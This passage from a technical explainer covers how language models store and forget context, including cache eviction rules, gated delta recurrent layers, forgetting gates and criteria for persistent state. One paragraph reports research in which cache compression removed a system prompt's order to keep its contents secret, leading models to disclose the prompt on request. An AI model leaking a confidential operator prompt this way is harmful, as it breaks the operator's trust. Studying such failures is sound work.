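Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues conclude that the upper layers need the prompt's form, but replacing the prompt's keys and values with zeros is a poor test of what happens without that form. A key of zeros gets a score of 0, which the softmax still turns into a share of attention, while its value contributes nothing. Zeroing also destroys the attention sinks, the first few tokens, where trained models place attention that isn't needed elsewhere.

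Removing an entry doesn't necessarily remove its information, since later entries may already contain it. In *Positions Are Not Facts*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models texts in which a later statement replaced an earlier one. For example, a character's creator changed from a man who works for Dark Horse Comics to one who works for Pixar. They asked who employed the original creator. Qwen3-4B still answered 74% of such questions correctly with the outdated statements' entries hidden. When the researchers also recomputed the later entries without those statements, accuracy fell to 33%.

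The information that survived could make answers less accurate. Recomputing raised the same model's accuracy on questions about the current facts from 86% to 94%. *KVEraser* (2026) describes the entries after a deleted passage as contaminated, and notes that exact erasure requires rerunning the model over the text that follows.

### Dropping the oldest text

When a text outgrows the context window, part of it must be dropped, and usually the service or the developer's program decides which part. The simplest policy is first in, first out, which keeps only the most recent tokens. Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling*, found that this works badly for long reasoning because the model loses the problem it is solving. They kept the prompt and a window of recent tokens. With a 100-token prompt and a 4,096-token window, the model never stores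 more than 4,196 tokens. This made Qwen3 models about three times faster at the same accuracy, without further training.

With a sliding window, the surviving cache entries can still hold traces of the dropped text. Each layer can in principle carry these traces one window further, but Muennighoff and colleagues put the practical reach at about one and a half windows. Other programs delete everything except the prompt and the last few hundred tokens, then process those again. This removes the traces too, so the model loses anything the remaining text doesn't mention.

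Summarising the text gives the model more influence over what is kept. When the text reaches a set length, the program has a model summarise it, then continues from the prompt and the summary. Products built on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 use this method, called compaction.

Designers can also limit some layers' access to old tokens. OpenAI's gpt-oss models alternate layers that attend only to a window of recent tokens with layers that attend to the whole text.

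### Fixed rules for removing cache entries

Serving software may remove entries well before the window is full, because a smaller cache lets it handle more users at once. Typically it sets a budget and applies a fixed rule whenever the cache exceeds it. StreamingLLM keeps the first few tokens and the most recent ones. H2O keeps the tokens that have received the most attention so far, with a score for token $i$ of

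$$s_i = \sum_{t'=i}^{t} a_{t'i}$$

where $a_{t'i}$ is the attention that position $t'$ paid to it. SnapKV counts attention only from recent positions. In both H2O and SnapKV, the model's own attention supplies the ranking, but training shaped that attention for reading the cache, not for choosing what to delete. (Some newer systems do learn what to keep.)

Discarding cached tokens can appear to do little harm on standard tests. In *DropKV* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B averaged 49.9 on a set of long-text tasks with its full cache, 48.9 with SnapKV and 44.1 with StreamingLLM. Implementation details can affect scores more than the rule for choosing which tokens to keep. *EpiKV* (2026) reports that H2O scored 61% on maths problems when the remaining tokens kept their original positions, and 1% when the software renumbered them.

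In September 2026, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Random Attention*, tested how much the choice of rule matters when a model reasons at length. Qwen3-4B solved 93.9% of a set of maths problems with its full cache. With a budget of 1,024 entries per head, plus a small buffer of recent tokens, it scored as follows:

| What the software keeps | Rule alone | Rule plus the whole prompt |
|---|---|---|
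| Most recent tokens | 24.6% | 84.3% |
| SnapKV's choice | 70.3% | 82.9% |
| Random tokens | 45.9% | 87.4% |

When the prompt was protected from deletion, deleting the rest at random worked better than either of the other rules. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the reasoning model restating results it still needs and to different heads keeping different tokens. Facts that appear only once lack this protection. When they stated a passcode once and asked for it 57 rounds of deletion later, the model never recovered it under random deletion and recovered it 0.4% of the time under SnapKV. With a rule that favours entries unlike the rest of the cache, the model recovered it 84% of the time, but this rule did worse than random deletion on most of the reasoning tests.

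A rule can also delete information before anyone knows it will be needed. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Error Certificates for KV-Cache Eviction via Randomized Design*, counted the questions that models answered correctly with a full cache but not with a reduced one. With a quarter-size cache, models lost 6% of their correct answers when the software had the question before deleting anything, and 40% to 58% when it had to delete first. In one of their conversations, an assistant with 15% of its cache gave a made-up wifi password with 97.7% confidence.

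Xie and Alanwar also prove that software using a fixed rule of this kind cannot determine how much error its deletions cause in the attention output. If the rule does not use the values to choose what to delete, changing the deleted values would leave everything it kept the same but could make that error arbitrarily large.

Compressing the KV cache can remove one instruction while keeping another. In *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025) gave models a system prompt that began with an order not to reveal its contents, followed by instructions for the task. As the researchers shrank the cache, several compression methods removed more of the first part than of the second. The models kept following the task instructions but disclosed them when a user asked, although neither the developer nor the model had chosen to drop the order.

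## What would count as a persistent variable with its own forgetting policy

A model with its own forgetting policy would drop or replace information by a rule that is part of the model. Serving software that deletes cache entries to save memory doesn't meet this description, because it follows the operator's budget. Some model designs come close, and several widely used models already include one of these designs, but researchers have no agreed standard for judging them.

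### Five criteria and a test for each

The criteria below are a proposal. They turn the definition of a persistent variable into things a researcher can check.

1. A researcher can identify the quantity at successive steps. To test this, locate the value at one step, either at a known place in memory or with a probe, and then read it at later steps without refitting the probe.
2. Changing it changes later behaviour. Replace the value with one from a different run, leave the text alone, and see whether later output fits the new value.
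3. It survives removal of the text it came from. Delete that text, along with any cache entries at its positions, and ask a question that needs the value.
4. An update rule can revise it. Give the model new information and check that the stored value itself changes, instead of a second value appearing beside it.
5. The system's own rule, fixed or learned, determines when the value fades or gives way to another. Run the model with no outside software deleting anything, and record when the value disappears and what triggers this.

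The toy recurrent network that halves its state before adding each input passes all five, so passing does not show how sophisticated a memory is.

Few people would dispute the second criterion, since a quantity with no effect on later steps is only a record. The third is more debatable, because a bank account has a balance even though the bank also keeps a record of every transaction. The criterion is useful because a model without the text can't derive the value again, so success shows that it carried the value forward. The result also depends on what a researcher removes, since deleting the tokens but keeping their cache entries is a much easier test than deleting both.

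The fifth requirement is the most disputable. A store that never lost anything would persist better than one that forgets, so forgetting can hardly be necessary for persistence. It is a separate requirement, and it matters because a model with limited memory has to lose something. People can also disagree about where the system ends. The H2O rule ranks cache entries by how much attention the model gives them, but an operator can swap it for another rule without retraining anything. It is reasonable to count a rule as the system's own if the model trained with it. The sliding windows in OpenAI's gpt-oss models would then count as the system's own fixed policy, and H2O would not. Somebody interested in the whole product's behaviour could reasonably count both.

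### Decay, erasure and writing

The gated delta rule, from Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, is the clearest case of a rule that both revises stored values and lets them fade. Each head of a recurrent layer keeps a matrix $S$ that links keys to values. At each token the layer updates the matrix and then reads from it with a query:

$$S_t = \alpha_t\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)\,S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t^\top q_t$$

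The key $k_t$ has length 1. The two gates, $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$, are numbers between 0 and 1 that the layer computes afresh for every token. The formula combines three operations:

- Decay multiplies the whole matrix by $\alpha_t$, which weakens every stored value equally.
- Erasure removes a share $\beta_t$ of whatever the matrix currently returns for the key $k_t$.
- Writing adds the same share of the new value $v_t$ under that key.

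Suppose the matrix stores two values under unrelated keys, 3 for the number of people in a room and 10 for the number of chairs. The layer then receives the key for people with the value 4.

| Gates | People | Chairs |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ | 3 | 10 |
| $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 1$ | 4 | 10 |
| $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.5$ | 3.5 | 10 |
| $\alpha = 0.9$, $\beta = 1$ | 4 | 9 |
| $\alpha = 0$, $\beta = 1$ | 4 | 0 |

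Plain linear attention would give 7 people because it only adds. In this example, the chairs stay at 10 because the keys are unrelated. If the keys had a dot product of 0.6, raising the people from 3 to 4 would also raise the chairs from 10 to 10.6. A matrix can hold only as many fully unrelated keys as each key has dimensions, and Yang and colleagues note that collisions are unavoidable beyond that number.

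They compared the gated delta rule with two simpler ones in models of 1.3 billion parameters. DeltaNet erases and writes but has no decay, and Mamba-2 decays and writes but can't erase one value selectively. Each model had to find a passkey in repetitive text or a number in ordinary essays. These are the percentages correct:

| Rule | Passkey, 8,000 tokens | Number in essays, 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
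| DeltaNet | 98.8 | 18.6 |
| Mamba-2 | 30.4 | 56.2 |
| Gated delta rule | 91.8 | 92.2 |

Repetitive text gives a model almost nothing else to store, so decay only does harm there. Essays fill the matrix with information that might matter, and a model that never clears it can no longer retrieve the passkey. None of these models keeps a KV cache, so the passkey must have survived in the recurrent state, which is good evidence for the third criterion. That survival is fragile, though. With essays of 8,000 tokens, twice the length the models trained on, the gated delta rule found the passkey only 29.6% of the time.

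The recurrent model averaged 30.6% on retrieval from real documents, compared with 37.0% for a Transformer. Versions of the recurrent model that also had attention over a window of recent tokens reached 39.0% and 40.1%. Results like these are a large part of the case for combining recurrent and attention layers.

In older recurrent networks such as the LSTM, the forget gate depends on both the new input and the stored state. Yang and colleagues point out that modern gates use only the input, because this lets training process a whole sequence in parallel. A gate can learn to clear the matrix when a new document begins, but it can't respond to how full the matrix is. What gets erased does depend on the matrix's contents, because the update subtracts what the matrix returns for the key, but the gates set the strength of that erasure from the input alone.

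Later designs refine each operation. Kimi Delta Attention, which the Chinese company Moonshot developed for its Kimi models, replaces the single $\alpha_t$ with a separate decay rate for each dimension of the key, so one part of the matrix can fade while another lasts. Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, keep this and also split $\beta_t$ into one gate for erasing and another for writing:

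$$S_t = \big(I - k_t (b_t \odot k_t)^\top\big)\,D_t\,S_{t-1} + k_t\,(w_t \odot v_t)^\top$$

Here $D_t$ holds the decay rates, $b_t$ is the erase gate, $w_t$ is the write gate, and $\odot$ multiplies vectors entry by entry. As *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) explains, the erase gate controls which features of the key to clear and the write gate controls which features of the value to store. Setting both gates to the same scalar gives Kimi Delta Attention.

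Separate erase and write gates make a simple counter possible. With no decay, an erase gate of 0, a write gate of 1 and a value of 1, the stored count goes from 3 to 4 when somebody enters the room. Under the original rule, one gate controls both operations, so writing the 1 also erases part of the 3. Hatamizadeh and colleagues found that their version did best overall among five recurrent designs with 1.3 billion parameters, and that its advantage was clearest when a text contained several competing keys.

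All of these rules erase only at the address where they write, which *Erase-then-Delta Attention* (2026) identifies as a weakness. If a model stored "Tuesday" under one key and the correction to Thursday arrives under a different one, the layer writes "Thursday" without erasing "Tuesday". The old value then fades only as fast as everything else in its part of the matrix. So a recurrent state can hold an outdated value beside the new one, much as an append-only cache does.

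### How long a decaying value lasts

If a layer multiplies a value by the same number $\gamma$ at every token, the share left after $n$ tokens is $\gamma^n$. Setting this to one half gives the half-life:

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln \gamma}$$

The half-life in tokens is ln(0.5) divided by the natural log of the decay. For a decay of 0.99, this is −0.693 divided by −0.01005, or about 69 tokens. For 0.63, it is −0.693 divided by −0.462, or 1.5 tokens. A decay of 0.999 gives about 693 tokens, so small differences near 1 matter a great deal.

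In June 2026, Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, let a language model learn its own decay rates. The model had 125 million parameters, 12 layers and ordinary attention. Oskin added units to its feedforward layers that detect a feature and remember it for a while. If $M_t$ is how strongly the feature is present at token $t$, on a scale from 0 to 1, half of the new units follow the rule

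$$E_t = \max(M_t,\ \gamma E_{t-1})$$

and the other half keep a decaying average. Every unit has its own $\gamma$, and all of them started near 0.99. By the end of training, the median unit of the first kind had a half-life of 1.52 tokens, which corresponds to a decay of about 0.63. Of these 1,536 units, 88.5% had a half-life under two tokens. The slowest had a decay of 0.963, or a half-life of about 18 tokens.

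Some of the units have recognisable functions. One responds to comparatives such as "more" and "rather" and makes "than" more likely. Its response to "rather" had a strength of 0.95. With a decay of 0.63, that would fall to 0.60 at the next token, where "than" usually comes, and to less than 0.01 after ten tokens. Other units link "neither" to "nor" and "made" to "by".

Oskin concludes that the network unlearned a permanent memory because a left-to-right language model needs a short one. But the memory was not really permanent to begin with, since at a decay of 0.99, less than a ten-thousandth of a value remains after 1,000 tokens. The model could also use attention for anything further back, so storing information in these units for long would have helped little. The result is better evidence about how a network divides work between two kinds of memory than about how long language models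 need to remember.

Learned forgetting also helped only modestly. On BLiMP, a test of grammar, the model scored 0.800 with learned decay and 0.795 with units that never forgot, while an ordinary model of the same size scored 0.807. Each score comes from a single training run with one pass through the data. The decay rates are also the same for every text once training ends. The gated delta rule, by contrast, computes a new gate $\alpha_t$ at each token, so a value can retain 41% of its size after 900 tokens with a gate of 0.999, then lose nine-tenths of what remains at a single token with a gate of 0.1.

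### Which released models have recurrent layers

Whether "a Transformer" has a rewritable state now depends on which model somebody means. Kvedaras and Rasymas (2026), in *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models*, read the configuration files of recent open-weight models on 3 November 2026. Several of the newest mix attention with Gated DeltaNet or Kimi Delta Attention:

| Model | Released | Recurrent layers | Attention layers | Recurrent state per conversation |
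|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Linear 48B | October 2025 | 20 | 7 | 42 MiB |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 69 | 24 | 433 MiB |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | August 2026 | 34 | 11 | 142 MiB |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | August 2026 | 36 | 12 | 111 MiB |
| Qwen3.8, 2.4 trillion parameters | August 2026 | 69 | 23 | 563 MiB |

Roughly three in four layers in each of these models are recurrent, as in Qwen3.5-397B. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models combine Mamba-2 layers with 6 to 12 attention layers. The largest of these fixed-size states uses only as much memory as LLaMA-2-7B's cache does for about 1,100 tokens.

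DeepSeek-V4, Mistral Large 3 and MiniMax-M3 have no recurrent layers. Models in the same family can also differ. GLM-5.3-Flash has recurrent layers but the larger GLM-5.3 does not, and Kimi gained them between K2.6 in April 2026 and K3 in July. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not release the weights or configuration files of Claude, GPT-6 or Gemini 4, so outsiders can't check those models in the same way.

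Kvedaras and Rasymas found that Kimi Linear's recurrent states affect its later predictions even when its attention layers have their caches. They were developing a way for one model to take over another's conversation without rereading it, by converting the first model's stored vectors into the second's format. When Kimi Linear took over, they rebuilt its recurrent states from predicted inputs. They then compared its predictions with those it makes after reading the text itself, using KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The divergence was 0.082 with the rebuilt states and 0.344 with the recurrent states set to zero. For comparison, just rounding the model's own states from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers produced a divergence of 0.045.

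The two researchers also copied recurrent states between Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.8-27B, with a small learned correction. The receiving model performed at about its usual level and found a fact hidden in 128,000 tokens. They had transferred the attention cache too, so finding the fact doesn't show that the recurrent state contained it.

Software can return to an earlier point in a conversation by ignoring the KV cache entries added since then. It can't do this with a recurrent layer, which overwrites its earlier state. SemiAnalysis' *Recurrent state* explains that software serving a hybrid model such as Qwen3.5 therefore has to save checkpoints along the way to reuse the opening of a text. Without a checkpoint, forking a conversation would mean processing the text again.

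### A forget gate inside attention

Designers can also add forgetting to a model while keeping its full cache. Lin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting Transformer*, put the forget gate of a recurrent network into ordinary softmax attention. Each head computes a gate $f_t$ between 0 and 1 from the current token and uses the gates to lower the scores of everything earlier:

$$o_i = \frac{\sum_{j \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_j + D_{ij})\,v_j}{\sum_{j \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_j + D_{ij})}, \qquad D_{ij} = \sum_{l=j+1}^{i} \ln f_l$$

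If a head sets its gate to 0.01 at the start of a new chapter, it divides the weight of every earlier token by 100 relative to the tokens from that point on. An earlier token can still match a later token's weight if its score is higher by $\ln 100$, or about 4.6.

The formula also limits what the gate can do. Later gates apply equally to any two older tokens, so they cancel out when the softmax compares those two. In the example of the meeting, a low gate at "Correction" would push down "Tuesday", but it would push down "The meeting" just as much. A head can fade the past as a whole, at a moment that depends on the content, but it can't single out one outdated entry. (Different heads can fade the past at different moments, which helps somewhat.)

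The Forgetting Transformer, with 760 million parameters and trained on about 48 billion tokens, predicted long texts better than a standard Transformer. It also retrieved facts hidden in a text almost perfectly at any distance up to its training length of 16,384 tokens. Three recurrent models did badly at this retrieval, and their predictions stopped improving after about 10,000 tokens of context. Some heads in the Forgetting Transformer learned to attend almost only to nearby tokens, while the attention of others barely decayed across the whole text. Gates that depend on the content also worked better than a fixed decay rate for each head.

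Whether the gate satisfies the fifth criterion depends on what counts as fading. Strictly, the gate only controls access to the stored keys and values, which stay in the cache unchanged. But an entry whose weight has fallen to a millionth has almost no effect on most later steps, and the model learned the rule that reduced the weight. Dilution in a standard Transformer is a weaker case of the same thing, because it ignores what the tokens contain. Neither mechanism meets the fourth criterion, because old values never change.

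### Choosing what stays in a limited cache

In *State Space Attention* (Çakar and Pehlevan, 2026), the model learns a rule for permanently deleting entries. A small second Transformer, called the scorer, replaces the first-in, first-out rule of an ordinary context window.

The text arrives in chunks of 16 tokens. In the largest models, the memory holds 34 older chunks, and the model can also read the current chunk and the one before it, for a total of 576 tokens. When a chunk becomes too old for the recent window, the scorer compares it with the 34 in memory and scores all 35. The model discards the chunk with the lowest score, which may be the new one. Because the scorer rescores the whole memory each time, the model can discard a chunk it kept earlier when a more useful one arrives.

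Training such a rule is difficult because a mistake may show up only thousands of tokens later, when the discarded chunk can no longer provide a training signal. Çakar and Pehlevan deal with this by replaying some of the examples the model got wrong. They force the memory to keep a chunk it had discarded, and if the answer improves, they adjust the scorer to favour that chunk. In a small comparison, neither of two runs without this replay learned to retrieve anything.

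The models have about 400 million parameters. One test hides facts in prose and asks for one of them, and the other, RULER, is a collection of long-text tasks. These are percentages correct on texts of about 8,000 tokens:

| Model | What it can read | Facts in prose | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Most recent 576 tokens | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| State Space Attention | 576 tokens, mostly chosen by the scorer | 96.6 | 56.4 |
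| Gated DeltaNet | Fixed-size recurrent state | 99.5 | 68.9 |
| Transformer | The whole text | 99.9 | 76.9 |

Fixed rules that selected entries before the question appeared, including H2O, scored between 5% and 8% on the facts, though the model they were used with had not been trained with deletions. Gated DeltaNet did better than State Space Attention on both tests, but it stayed at chance on a puzzle that required following 16 links through a string of characters, where State Space Attention got 99.5% of the tokens right. The puzzle fits within 576 tokens, so that result reflects the advantage of keeping exact entries over a compressed matrix, not the choice of what to keep.

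A learned forgetting policy can be a poor one. After ordinary pretraining, the scorer had learned a rule that ignored the chunks' content. On long texts it kept 15 chunks from the beginning and the 19 most recent, and predictions were much worse than if it had kept the latest 34. It became selective only after further training on tasks that needed old information. Even then, it kept so many old chunks that too little recent text was left, which made the model worse at ordinary prediction. Each result for the largest models comes from a single training run.

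As in a standard Transformer, traces of deleted text survived in later entries. In a smaller version of the model, Çakar and Pehlevan looked at cases where the chunk with the answer was deleted, but memory still held a chunk that the model had processed while the answer was readable. The model answered 63% of these correctly, and 47% when the information had to pass through two such chunks. Such cases made up only about 4% of the data.

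### Rewriting the cache

State Space Attention chooses which entries to keep but never edits them. The model that Oomerjee and colleagues built does the opposite. They added a second network, the Cache Processor, to a pretrained model. Whenever the model finishes a line of reasoning, the Processor rewrites the keys and values for that line, along with 32 earlier entries that the line attended to most. It adds a learned correction to each of them:

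$$k \leftarrow k + \sigma(g)\,\Delta_k, \qquad v \leftarrow v + \sigma(g)\,\Delta_v$$

The Processor produces the corrections $\Delta_k$ and $\Delta_v$, and $\sigma(g)$, a number between 0 and 1, sets their strength in each layer. The Processor has no causal mask, so a later entry can affect an earlier one. In principle, the entry at "Tuesday" could change to reflect the later correction to Thursday.

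The researchers trained the Processor to make the next line of reasoning easier to predict, while keeping the original model's weights frozen. Accuracy on maths and logic problems usually rose by a few percentage points. The largest gain was on a set of short word problems, where Llama 3.2 1B went from 38.0% to 44.6%. Not every score rose, and the 3B model fell from 22.1% to 20.1% on a logic test. Extra training explains only some of the gain. When the researchers trained the original 1B model for the same number of passes through the data, the Processor still scored higher for most training lengths on four of the seven tests.

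The rewriting changed the values noticeably but hardly changed the keys, so the Processor mostly altered what an entry contains, not which queries match it. It did so mostly in the earliest layers. This meets the fourth criterion in the sense that a stored value changes. However, whether a rewrite replaces an outdated fact with a current one was not tested, and better scores on maths problems could come from the additional computation alone. The Processor also never removes anything, so the cache keeps growing.

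### A separate state beside a pretrained model

All the designs so far work on the model's own layers or cache. *Recursive State-Augmented Language Models* instead leaves GPT-2-small frozen and gives it a separate state of 64 numbers. After each turn of a conversation, a small recurrent network combines the state with an encoding of that turn. The new state then adjusts how GPT-2 processes the next turn, for example by strengthening or weakening a set of learned changes to its attention weights. The experiments remove all earlier turns from GPT-2's context, so earlier information can reach the answer only through the state.

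In the main test, a speaker has one of four secret codes (19, 44, 90 or 93) and gives three clues over three turns. "My codeword is greater than 58" leaves 90 and 93, and a clue that the code is odd would then leave only 93. On the fourth turn, the model has to name the code. The best common version got 89.1% right, compared with 88.0% for a GPT-2 trained on the task that could read all three clues. Always giving the most common code would have scored 34.4%.

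Two interventions confirmed that the answers depended on the state. Resetting the state to zero just before the question reduced accuracy to 31.2%, and replacing it with the state from another conversation reduced accuracy to 33.9%. These interventions directly test the second and third criteria together, and the model meets both. The evidence is cleaner than in most experiments on larger models because the clues were available to GPT-2 only through the state.

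The task requires very little memory, since picking one of four codes takes only two bits. When the state had to carry a word that the model had not seen as a code in training, three versions ranked the right word first among 64 candidates between 36% and 45% of the time, but almost never produced it. A trained GPT-2 that could read the earlier turn was right every time. The clues also never contradict each other, so the state has to narrow down the possibilities but never has to give up an answer it had reached. Haq's paper lists overwriting and retention over longer conversations among the questions still to test. The recurrent network has gates that can discard old information, and unlike those in the gated delta rule, they take the current state into account. But four-turn conversations provide little evidence of what these gates have learned.

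### The criteria applied

The cache in a standard Transformer meets the first two criteria, and it meets the third if its entries stay in place. It fails the fourth, so it does not count as a persistent variable with its own forgetting policy.

The J-space is harder to classify. Its concepts can recur even if the model recomputes them each time, so recurrence does not show that they persist. New content can displace them, which resembles a replacement rule, but this changes nothing in the cache.

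An agent's notes file is text that the model, or the program around it, writes and reads back later. It is easy to identify, edit and keep after the conversation ends, much like the private notes that let models play Hangman. The file can meet every criterion if "the system" means the whole agent and the agent has some rule for removing old notes, but it doesn't belong in the table if "the system" means the network alone, because the file is outside the network.

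| Criterion | Activations | KV cache | J-space | Recurrent layer's state | Agent's notes file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable at successive steps | No, the software discards most of them | Yes | Partly, since the same concept may form afresh at each token | Yes | Yes |
| Changing it changes later behaviour | Only through the keys and values they produce | Yes | Yes, through the cache | Yes | Yes, if the model reads the file |
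| Survives removal of the source text | No | Yes if its entries stay, only in traces if they go too | Shown for inserted concepts only | Yes, but less reliably in long texts | Yes |
| An update rule can revise it | No | No, the model only adds entries | New concepts displace old ones, with no stored value to revise | Yes, at the key it writes to | Yes |
| The system's own rule governs forgetting | No | No, apart from the dilution of attention | Partly, by displacement | Yes, through learned gates | Only if the agent has such a rule |
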